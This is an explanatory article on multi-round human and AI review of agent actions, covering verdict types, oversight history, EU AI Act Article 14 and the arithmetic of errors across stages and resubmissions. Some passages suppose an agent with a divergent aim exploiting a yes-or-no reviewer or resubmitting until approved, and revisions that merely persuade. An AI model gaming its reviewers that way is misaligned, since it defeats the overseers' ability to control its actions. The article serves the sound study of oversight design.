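# Multi-round review of AI-proposed actions: approval, revision and veto as human oversight

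## What multi-round review of AI actions is

Multi-round review is a way of supervising AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending an email, changing a file or moving money, as well as produce text. Before the agent carries out an action, it proposes the action to a reviewer, either a person or another AI model. The reviewer approves the proposal, sends it back with comments or forbids it. If the agent submits a revised version, the reviewer checks it again, and this can happen several times before the agent acts.

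When the reviewer is a person, multi-round review is a form of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. In multi-round review, people monitor and intervene at the same point, since the action does not proceed until someone has examined it and made a decision.

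### One cycle, from proposal to payment

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI accounts agent has a £48,000 invoice from a regular supplier whose bank details have just changed. Company policy requires someone to confirm any such change by phoning the supplier before money goes out, but nobody has called. The agent proposes to pay the full sum into the new account today.

The software around the model, which Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, must first stop the payment from going ahead automatically. In the sequence that *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes, the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. A rule written in advance can trigger the pause ("review every payment to a changed account"), and so can the component that coordinates the agents, when it detects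 unusual behaviour or rising costs.

Next the reviewer needs something to look at. A box reading "Pay £48,000? Yes/No" gives very little to go on. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, proposes a bundle of six items in place of a chat transcript. It carries over to the invoice fairly well:

| Item in the bundle | What it would hold for the invoice |
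| --- | --- |
| Proposed change | £48,000 to the new account, today |
| Preconditions | Goods received; invoice matches the order; new bank details confirmed by phone |
| Checks | Invoice and order match; no record of a phone call |
| Staged rollout | A very small first payment, with the rest to follow |
| Rollback | Whom to contact at the bank to recall the money, and how soon |
| Pointers to evidence | The invoice, the order, the notice of the change, the old bank details |

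The rollback row is the weak one, because a network engineer can often restore an old configuration, but a company that has paid the wrong account may never get the money back.

The reviewer now gives one of four verdicts: approve, revise, veto (forbid the action without asking for a new version) or escalate (pass the decision to someone else). The reviewer spots the missing call and chooses revise, with the comment "phone the supplier on the number we held before the change, and attach a note of the call". The agent asks an accounts clerk to phone. The supplier confirms the new account, and the agent resubmits the same payment with the clerk's note attached. In the second round, the reviewer approves the payment and the money goes out.

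If the supplier had known nothing about new bank details, the right second verdict would have been a veto. The reviewer might have escalated to the finance director if nobody had answered the phone for two days. Many loops also have a revision budget, which limits the number of revisions. When it runs out, the process either stops, which in this case would leave the invoice unpaid, or hands the case to a person.

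### The vocabulary

The proposer is the AI system that puts forward an action, and the evaluator is the person or model that judges the action before it is carried out. In the payment case, the evaluator might be a finance manager or a second model instructed to check payments. One model could fill both roles, but Zhu and Cai warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) against making the acting model the only judge of its own work, because it tends to misjudge the same cases in which it acts wrongly.

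A round is one pass of proposal and verdict. The invoice took two rounds because the revised proposal needed its own verdict. A stage is one of several reviews of the same proposal, each by a different evaluator. If the company sends every payment through an automatic rule check, then a model, then a manager, it has three stages, and a sound proposal can clear all of them in a single round. If the manager asks for a revision, the company has to decide whether the new version goes back to the rule check or straight to the manager.

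Evaluators make two kinds of error. A false approval lets a bad action through, as when the manager overlooks the missing call and approves the first version. A false rejection returns or blocks a good action, as when the manager vetoes the second version, which includes the call note, because £48,000 looks like a lot.

Both terms need a standard for "bad", and the choice of standard can change how a verdict is scored. In the invoice example, suppose the new account does belong to the supplier. Paying on the first day would have broken the company's policy but lost no money. A company that counted only lost money would score the manager's decision to return the first version as a false rejection, because it delayed a payment to the right account. The sensible standard is what a well-informed person applying the company's rules would have allowed at the time of the decision. By that standard,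 the first version was bad whoever owned the account, and the manager was right to return it.

### Review, monitoring and training

"Human in the loop" covers many different jobs. Zhu and Cai's list includes setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of activity, stepping in during execution, inspecting the result and investigating an incident. What the person can catch depends on the job. Somebody who approves the plan "pay this week's invoices" can't catch a wrong account number inside it, while somebody who sees every operation may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, Zhu and Cai call the exchange "notification rather than control".

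In multi-round review, the agent waits for a verdict before it acts, whereas in monitoring it carries on while somebody watches or checks the record afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints separately from monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. It also suggests combining them because agents now carry out chains of action too long for people to approve every step. People therefore have to choose which steps need approval, according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Sending £48,000 to an unfamiliar account, unlike opening the invoice to read it, is an obvious candidate.

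One system can review an agent's work both before and after it acts. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow with a review before the agent executes a plan, where an unresolved choice of any consequence leads to a question for the user. Other reviews come before the agent reports its results. One of these starts, among other triggers, after 10 tool calls (requests from the agent to outside software) or five minutes of execution. Only the review before execution can prevent a bad step, because a review before the report comes after the step has happened and can only lead to correcting the work or qualifying the claims about it.

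Multi-round review also differs from feedback for training. The manager's comment on a returned invoice changes that proposal but not the model's parameters, so the agent may forget the phone call again next month. Training on the manager's verdicts might correct the habit, but it can't undo a payment that has already been made. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between real-time oversight, which corrects or halts single outputs, and systemic oversight, which looks across many outputs and may lead to redesign or retraining. In practice, the same verdict is often used for both review and training. For example, *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes an earlier method that treats the moment when a person steps in as a negative reward for the robot.

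### Where the pattern comes from

The idea of grading how far a machine may go before a person has a say is older than modern AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which dealt with remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they were countering the popular view that a system was either automated or not.

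The original scale, reproduced in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), has ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to implement. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anybody. The important boundary for review is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer selects an action and implements it if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". If the finance manager is on holiday, the £48,000 is therefore sent at level 6 but not at level 5.

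The scale has drawn plenty of criticism. Tsamados and colleagues cite complaints that it lacks empirical validation and add that no proper guidance exists on how to apply the levels in different settings. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, however, Sheridan and Verplank never intended the scale as design guidance. The scale also falls short for multi-round review because none of its ten levels has the person send an action back for a second attempt.

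Nearly forty years later, in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee agents learning Atari games by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. The researchers declared certain outcomes catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and replace them as overseer. They set its threshold so that it would almost never miss a catastrophe (a false approval), even though it would then block some harmless moves (false rejections).

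Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of the three games. Blocking reduced that number to zero in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, it reduced deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001.

Agents that received the penalty but were not blocked caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but they never stopped causing them. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues attributed this to forgetting. As the agent kept learning, it forgot to avoid catastrophes and had to cause new ones to relearn this. So the penalty made bad proposals rarer, but only the block kept the remaining ones from taking effect.

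These were easy conditions for an evaluator. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, so the person had to see trouble coming but needed no skill at the game. An invoice is harder to review because nothing on the page shows who owns the bank account. Human time was still a problem, as the researchers estimated that other Atari games would take years of it. Later work in robot learning has moved more of the job to machines. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learning agent to decide when to intervene and which correction to make, and keeps human takeover as a backstop.

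The most familiar descendants are the approval prompts of today's agents, including coding agents, which stop during a task to ask for permission. The person who answers is usually the user, who wants the task finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this person's role to three traditions. The duty to prevent accidental harm comes from aviation, the duty to authorise serious actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and the practice of using people's responses as training data comes from machine learning.

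Language models add the revise verdict to this history. The agent in Saunders's games could not read an objection, so the person had to supply the safe action. An agent built on a language model can read a written comment and propose a different action, which makes several rounds of review possible.

### The argument for it, in five premises

The argument for multi-round review is that a second look catches mistakes, and more looks should catch more. In full, it rests on five premises.

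1. The evaluator can tell good proposals from bad. In symbols, P(approve | good) > P(approve | bad): a good proposal has a better chance of approval than a bad one. A manager who passes 95% of sound payments and 95% of unsound ones has sorted nothing. Gaube and colleagues split the ability into parts. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on it, the overseer also needs the authority and a workable way to intervene.
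2. Feedback produces better proposals. "Phone the supplier" has to lead to a phone call, and not to a more persuasive paragraph about why the payment is urgent. Revision must also not spoil proposals that were right to begin with.
3. Further reviews add information. If the model and the manager both rely on the same notice of the new bank details, the manager's approval may say little that the model's did not.
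4. The evaluator's care lasts. The two-hundredth payment of the week has to get roughly the attention that the first one got.
5. Approval remains a sign of quality when proposals are shaped to win it. A proposer that revises until the evaluator says yes, or that has learned from past verdicts, is under pressure to produce whatever gets approved. That has to stay close to what is actually good.

Not every design depends on all five premises. A single yes-or-no gate doesn't need the premise about feedback, because the proposer can't revise and resubmit. A design that allows revision does need it, and also depends more on approval staying meaningful, since the proposer gets several attempts at the same evaluator. Adding stages makes the design depend on the premise about added information. Evidence against one premise may therefore count against a particular feature of the loop without undermining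 the rest. The following sections test each premise in turn.

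## What approve, revise and veto each allow the evaluator to do

Each of the four verdicts gives the evaluator a different power over the proposed action.

| Verdict | Effect on this version of the action | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | It runs exactly as proposed | The agent acts |
| Revise | It does not run | The agent receives feedback and submits a changed version, which needs its own verdict |
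| Veto | It does not run | Nobody asks for another version |
| Escalate | It waits | Another evaluator, usually a person, decides |

Approval covers one version of one action. A manager who approves a payment of £48,000 to the supplier's new account has not allowed the agent to send £49,000, or to send the same sum again next month.

The scope of a veto is more open to dispute. The veto forbids that payment, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may now propose paying the old account, or paying the new one next week. A final veto closes the matter until a person reopens it. If a veto allows resubmission, the agent can propose the payment again without being asked, so the verdict works much like revise without the comment. Resubmission gives a second chance to sound payments that the manager wrongly blocked, but also to unsound ones.

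People also use "revise" for two practices. The evaluator can ask for another version, or can change the action directly, for example by cutting the £48,000 to a £1 test payment and releasing it. The human overseer in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments changed actions directly. Editing is quick and produces exactly what the evaluator wants, but the evaluator is then doing the proposer's job, and nobody reviews the edited action before it runs. Under the definition in the table, only the request for another version is a revise verdict. An edit is a veto followed by a new action by the evaluator, and for a large payment somebody else should check it.

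Escalation helps only if the next evaluator knows more or has more authority. Passing the invoice to a colleague who sees the same invoice and the same notice of new bank details mostly adds delay.

### What silence means

A review system needs a rule for what happens when the evaluator doesn't respond, for example because a manager is on holiday or a model has timed out. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish management by consent (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), where the machine acts only once the person agrees, from management by exception (level 6), where it acts unless the person objects. A log might record "approved" in both cases, but under management by exception that could mean either that somebody read the proposal and agreed or that nobody opened it.

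Lawmakers sometimes deliberately let silence count as consent. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can adopt supplementary rules called delegated acts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets such a rule take effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either institution can extend the period by another three months. Silence is an acceptable sign of consent there because both institutions have their own staff and months to read one document. It is a much weaker sign when a manager has only ten minutes to stop a payment.

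The right default when time runs out depends on whether acting or waiting would do more harm. If a security agent wants to disconnect an infected laptop at 3 a.m., waiting until morning could be worse than a needless disconnection, which anyone can undo. With the invoice, waiting annoys a supplier, while a wrong payment may lose £48,000 for good. A system can also escalate the decision, which keeps the action on hold without letting it lapse.

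Management by exception also requires the person to decide when to step in. Early on, there is little evidence that anything is wrong, so intervening is hard to justify. Once the evidence is clear, the person may have to take over a situation that is already getting worse. This problem doesn't arise when an action waits for the person's consent.

### Consent without the information to use it

A person may give uninformed consent even when a system waits for it before acting. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

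The conflicts were of the two types that *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) had defined. A goal conflict arises from an instruction that is itself wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unwanted way.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed action go ahead. They were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, above all when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives the example of a flight computer that deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent when a pilot enters a new runway. The deletion makes sense if the aircraft will land from the opposite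 direction, but not if the new runway is parallel to the old one. Pilots don't expect it, so they often don't look for it. The equivalent for the accounts agent would be a request to update a supplier's bank details that also released every payment on hold for that supplier.

Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page that revealed one error still missed it, which Olson attributes to a cluttered layout full of similar numbers. Pilots whose system loaded the instructions automatically were less likely to notice the impossible descent. When the aircraft then climbed, they intervened late or in the wrong place, for instance by troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed faulty.

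Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and, less obviously, low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection.

These pilots were qualified and had real power to refuse, but the cockpit computers of the time gave them little explanation of what the automation was about to do and why. An agent built on a language model can describe the side effects of its proposal in plain English, but this helps only if the description is complete.

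This situation fits the distinction that *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate's choice of project, and both put effort into learning what the possible projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E and then picks her favourite. If she fails, she accepts the subordinate's favourite, provided the subordinate has learned enough to suggest one, which happens with probability e.

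Let B be the value to the boss of her own favourite. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when their interests are closer. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, the boss can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.6, the boss gets 0.632B on average. The subordinate's suggestion goes through unexamined in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases, although the boss has the right to overrule it each time. If she learns enough to judge in half of cases (E = 0.5), that share falls to 45% and her average rises to 0.77B.

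The boss in the model rubber-stamps the subordinate's favourite project because it is worth something to her, while a project she picked blindly could be disastrous. Assuming that the proposal has value to the reviewer is too generous for some AI proposals. If a payment that looks normal might go to a thief, an uninformed manager could do better by refusing it.

Aghion and Tirole also show how overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate. They note that company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. An evaluator who first hears about a task when asked for approval has much the same problem.

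### Why a yes-or-no power is weak

Even a well-informed evaluator can get a poor result if the only choices are yes and no. Suppose an agent handles an advertising budget, currently £1,000 a month. The manager would ideally spend £3,000, but the agent aims for £10,000 because its target is to reach as many people as possible.

The current budget is £1,000, the manager wants £3,000, and the agent proposes £5,000. If only the distance from £3,000 matters, the manager is equally well off with the current budget and the proposal. If the manager approves proposals in a tie, the budget rises to £5,000 with no gain to the manager. A manager with the power to amend would change the proposal to £3,000.

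This is a one-person version of a model by Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They modeled local referendums, where an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and residents can only accept or reject it. If the residents reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official doesn't control. The worse that level is for the residents, the larger the budget the official can get them to approve.

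In the advertising example, if the fall-back is s thousand pounds and s is below 3, the highest budget the manager will accept is 6 − s thousand pounds. A fall-back of £1,000 therefore gives £5,000, and a fall-back of zero gives £6,000. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off if the official may raise some money without asking them. If the agent could spend £2,000 without approval, the fall-back would rise to £2,000 and the manager would accept at most £4,000. Giving up some control would bring the budget closer to the £3,000 the manager prefers.

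The argument applies to AI review only to the extent that the agent's aim differs from the evaluator's. An agent that also aimed for £3,000 would propose it, and the power to amend would add nothing. An agent that is bad at budgeting might propose £2,000 as easily as £5,000. Amending the proposal would still correct the mistake, but the agent would not be exploiting the manager's dislike of the current budget. Romer and Rosenthal's official also knows exactly what voters will accept, which an agent may not.

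Romer and Rosenthal consider only a single vote, but the example extends to several rounds in which the manager can ask for revisions. The manager can return the £5,000 proposal with the comment "make it £3,000", and an agent that follows instructions will do so. An agent set on a larger budget could keep resubmitting £5,000 until no revisions were left, and the manager would again have to choose between £5,000 and £1,000. The power to request a revision is therefore as useful as the power to amend only if the agent complies, or if somebody who can amend takes over at the end. If the last round goes to a finance director who will set £3,000, the manager can safely refuse anything worse, and the agent gains nothing by holding out.

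Redirecting a machine can also be harder in practice than stopping it. In a study of airline pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control.

### When the evaluator may replace the action

The power to amend looks attractive in the advertising example, which assumes that the evaluator knows the right answer. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested what happens when a language model has that power and often gets the answer wrong.

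In each task, a proposer chose one of seven options. The choice was supposed to satisfy a fixed constraint and be the best of the options that did. A proposal could therefore be correct, violating (it broke the constraint) or compliant but suboptimal (it satisfied the constraint, but a better compliant option existed). A reviewing model saw the task and the proposal, filled in a structured record and recommended an option.

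Ali then applied two rules to the same recommendation. Under broad override, the recommendation became the final decision if the software could read it. Under the evidence gate, it replaced the proposal only if the record correctly showed that the proposal broke the constraint and the recommendation didn't. A program checked the record against the task data.

The first set of 96 tasks concerned "spatial policy". Seven imaginary people each had a preferred point on a map of possible policies. The chosen policy had to lie within a set distance of one protected person's point. Within that limit, it had to be as close as possible to everyone's points overall. The second set, also of 96 tasks, asked for the portfolio of public projects with the greatest benefit that stayed within a budget and gave a protected group a minimum level of coverage. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, each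 reviewed every task three times, once with each type of proposal.

On the spatial tasks, broad override spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals with each model. The gate spoiled none. This table gives the gate's effect on the share of cases that ended with the best option, in percentage points compared with broad override:

| Tasks and reviewer | Correct proposals | Violating proposals | Compliant but suboptimal proposals |
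| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial policy, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial policy, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

Ali points out that the rules alone determine the direction of some effects, since the gate cannot spoil a correct proposal or improve a compliant one. The experiment measures the size of the gains and losses, which varies widely. On the spatial tasks under broad override, reviewers reached the best policy in only 23 (Qwen) and 24 (Mistral) of 288 reviews. They were much better at improving portfolios, so blocking their improvements lost 51.0 and 87.5 points.

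Which rule works better therefore depends on what the proposer tends to get wrong. Among portfolios that satisfied the constraints, the gate did better than broad override only if more than 46.2% of proposals were already correct when Qwen reviewed them, or 68.3% when Mistral did. When Ali let the models make their own spatial proposals, Qwen got 8 of 96 right and Mistral got 4. Broad override by a second call to the same model corrected 2 of Qwen's errors but spoiled 7 of its 8 correct proposals. For Mistral, it corrected 6 errors but spoiled all 4 correct proposals. The gate spoiled no correct proposals, but it corrected only one error for Qwen and none for Mistral.

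The reviewers may have changed so much because the form always asked them for a recommendation. Ali tested this on 48 of the spatial tasks by giving the reviewers an explicit choice to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals, but it also retained all 48 suboptimal ones and 19 of the 48 violating ones. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse options, three of which broke the constraint. It did far better on violating proposals, replacing 47 of 48 with compliant options, and it found the best option for 30 of the 48 suboptimal ones.

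Neither model ever chose to escalate. If one had, the original proposal would have stood, because the experiment had no second evaluator. The proposal also stood if the software couldn't read the evaluator's response, so a failed review counted as approval. With real payments, an escalation or an unreadable response should put the action on hold.

The figures may not hold for deployed agents, because the tasks are synthetic, with seven options and a known right answer, and both models are small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger reviewer may spoil far fewer correct proposals, but the trade-off would remain, since any reviewer with enough power to improve compliant proposals could also ruin correct ones. Ali suggests a mixed design, which the study didn't test. The reviewer could act alone on violations that a program can verify, such as a breach of a rule compiled from a written policy,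 and would send other improvements to a person, a further vote or a more resource-intensive check. In the accounts agent's case, the reviewer could then block the payment over a missing phone call, but would have to ask the manager if it merely preferred to pay next week.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act makes some of these powers legal requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

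The provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its human overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the full wording, which comes to this:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
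- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state.

The last two are powers over the system, and the other three concern the knowledge and judgement an overseer needs to use those powers well. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the article calls for some real authority as well as formal authority. But nothing on the list requires the system to wait for approval or offer a revised version. The right to reverse an output is also of little use when the output is a payment the bank can't recall.

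The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is much closer to management by consent. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A missing response therefore has the same effect as a refusal. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where that law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

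According to the Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people can come from the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. The second confirmation may then add less than it appears to, particularly if both people compare the same pair of poor photographs.

None of these requirements applies yet. Under the European Union's amending regulation, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products that other EU laws already regulate. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the amendments. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and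 deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

How regulators will test compliance is less settled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* considers options from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether the oversight works. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but would need something more like Olson and Sarter's simulated descents to find out whether an overseer would notice a problem in time to press it.

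## How errors add up across stages and rounds

An evaluator with full power to stop an action will still sometimes approve a bad one. The effect of adding another review depends on how the company combines the verdicts.

### Combining two verdicts

Let b be the chance that one review approves a bad proposal, and g the chance that it approves a good one. Suppose n reviewers judge independently, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

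If all n reviewers must approve (serial review), a bad proposal gets through with probability bⁿ and a good one with probability gⁿ. Both probabilities shrink as n grows, so false approvals fall and false rejections rise. If any one approval is enough (parallel review), a proposal fails only when every reviewer rejects it. A bad proposal then gets through with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ and a good one with probability 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ, so false approvals rise and false rejections fall as n grows.

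Say an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad, and each review approves 10% of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones. On average, this happens:

| Arrangement | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked | Bad share of approved actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One review | 5 | 47.5 | 0.6% |
| Two reviews, both must approve | 0.5 | 92.6 | 0.06% |
| Two reviews, either may approve | 9.5 | 2.4 | 1.0% |
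| Two stages of two reviewers each; either may approve within a stage, but both stages must approve | 1.8 | 4.7 | 0.2% |

Requiring a second approval stops 4.5 more bad actions but blocks 45 more good ones, so it is worth having only if a bad action does more than about ten times as much harm as blocking a good one. Paying £48,000 to a thief is easily more than ten times as harmful as paying a supplier late, but letting through a badly formatted spreadsheet probably isn't ten times as harmful as blocking a good one.

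The last arrangement reduces both kinds of error but takes up to four reviews per proposal. Sah (1991) compares such designs to the Moore–Shannon theorem in engineering, by which unreliable components in the right arrangement can make a completely reliable system. However, this requires infinitely many components, which in economic terms means infinite cost.

If reviewers can't tell good from bad (g equals b), more stages only change how many proposals get through.

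### Hierarchies and polyarchies

This way of thinking about organisations comes from economics. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two systems for choosing projects when everyone's judgement is fallible. In a hierarchy, which represented a bureaucratic economy, a project needs approval from a lower bureau and then from a higher one. In a polyarchy, which represented a market economy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another.

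The 1985 working-paper version explains that the choice between the two systems depends on projects with split verdicts, since both treat unanimous verdicts alike. In the example above, two reviewers would disagree on about 90 good and 9 bad proposals. A polyarchy approves all of these and a hierarchy approves none. If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the polyarchy does better when a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. A larger share of good projects also favours the polyarchy.

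The results so far assume that reviewers' strictness is fixed. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose it, firms in a polyarchy set a higher bar than bureaus in a hierarchy. A firm knows that nobody will recheck its approvals and that some of the projects it sees have already been rejected elsewhere, while a bureau knows that another bureau also screens whatever gets approved. Letting reviewers choose their strictness can overturn the earlier results. In one case they work out, the polyarchy earns more when fewer than half the projects are good.

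The same adjustment could undo much of the benefit a company expects from a second stage. Suppose both reviewers relax because they know about each other, and each now approves 30% of bad proposals and 99% of good ones. Together they approve 4.5 bad actions and block 19 good ones. Both numbers are lower than with a single review, but the company added the second stage to cut approved bad actions from 5 to 0.5.

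Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, tested the theory on 609 mutual funds, which made 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007. In 233 funds the managers had to agree on a purchase, in 52 each manager could buy independently, and 324 had a single manager. Csaszar counted a purchase as an error of commission if the stock later did worse than the average of the stocks the fund might have bought. Not buying a stock that did at least as well as that average was an error of omission.

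The results fit the theory. Funds whose managers could buy independently bought an average of 26.1 stocks a quarter, compared with 15.9 for funds whose managers all had to agree. On a standardised scale, the independent funds' omission errors were 0.15 to 0.17 points lower and their commission errors 0.15 to 0.18 points higher, depending on Csaszar's controls. Funds with one manager fell in between, though not by a statistically significant margin.

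Structure had small effects, explaining no more than about 2% of the variation in either error even with the control variables. Csaszar expects larger effects elsewhere because stock returns are hard to predict. Structures that reduced one error increased the other, so the two added up to about the same total under every structure, and that total was no better than picking stocks at random.

Structure also had no detectable effect on decisions to sell. Fund managers told Csaszar that they deliberated over purchases but sold semi-automatically. This is some evidence that an approval rule matters only where people use their judgement. However, the funds had chosen their own structures, so other differences between them could explain the results.

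Long chains of approval show the limits of the simple formula. Csaszar cites a report that Procter & Gamble often reviewed new product proposals more than 40 times before they reached the chief executive. If each of 40 independent reviews passed 95% of good proposals, only 13% would get through all of them. Presumably the reviewers were more lenient than that, or tended to agree with one another.

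### Sending the same proposal back

Repeated rounds follow the parallel formula if the agent can resubmit a rejected proposal unchanged and the evaluator starts afresh each time. A bad proposal that has five chances gets through with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Applied to the 1,000 proposals, the rounds go like this:

| Round | Good proposals under review | Bad proposals under review | Good approved | Bad approved |
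| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 950 | 50 | 902.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 45 | 45.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 40.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 36.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | almost none | 32.8 | almost none | 3.3 |

By the end, nearly all the good proposals have passed, but so have about 20 of the 50 bad ones. The share of approved actions that are bad has risen from 0.6% to 2.1%.

Round 2 is worthwhile if approving a bad action does less than ten times as much harm as blocking a good one. From round 3 onwards, the evaluator approves more bad actions than good ones. It is as good at the job as before, but most of the proposals it now sees are bad. Bad proposals make up 5% of the original pool, 49% of those rejected once and 94% of those rejected twice. On these numbers, allowing one resubmission gives almost all the benefit of resubmitting proposals unchanged.

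An evaluator who remembers earlier rounds can use this information. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if firms label the projects they reject, another firm can hold those projects to a different standard. A manager who sees "rejected twice, nothing changed" on an invoice should similarly want much stronger evidence before paying it. But an evaluator who relies so heavily on memory that they just repeat the earlier verdict will approve 5 bad actions and block 47.5 good ones however many rounds there are, because the wrongly rejected proposals are never reconsidered.

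Resubmission looks much better when the proposals improve. Suppose that feedback turns half of the returned bad proposals into good ones each time and never makes a good one bad. Five rounds then approve about 9 bad actions and 989 good ones, so the share of bad actions among those approved is 0.9% instead of 2.1%. That is still more bad actions than the 5 a single review would have approved, because later rounds can only add to the false approvals of round 1, even when the revisions are excellent.

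Reducing false approvals requires a stricter evaluator, and a revision loop makes strictness less harmful because a wrongly returned proposal can be resubmitted. Suppose the evaluator now approves only 3% of bad proposals and 85% of good ones in each round. With the same rate of improvement, five rounds produce about 3 bad actions and 994 good ones. Both figures are better than those from a single review at the original strictness, but the process takes roughly a quarter more reviews. If the proposals came back unchanged, the strict evaluator would let through about 7 bad actions. The arithmetic therefore supports multi-round review when revision fixes real faults. Revisions that only make bad proposals more convincing would raise b from round to round.

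### Fresh attempts against a fallible check

In some loops, the proposer discards a rejected proposal and starts again. AI researchers call this resampling. A model generates answers until a verifier, such as a set of software tests, accepts one. In 2024, many researchers hoped that cheap, weak models could match strong ones with enough attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether repeated attempts could make up for using a weaker model. They had models write short Python programs, checked these with a benchmark's original tests, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which programs worked. Some weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

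Stroebl and colleagues then gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests, and left computation out of the score. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, and with a high enough penalty it was best to make no attempts.

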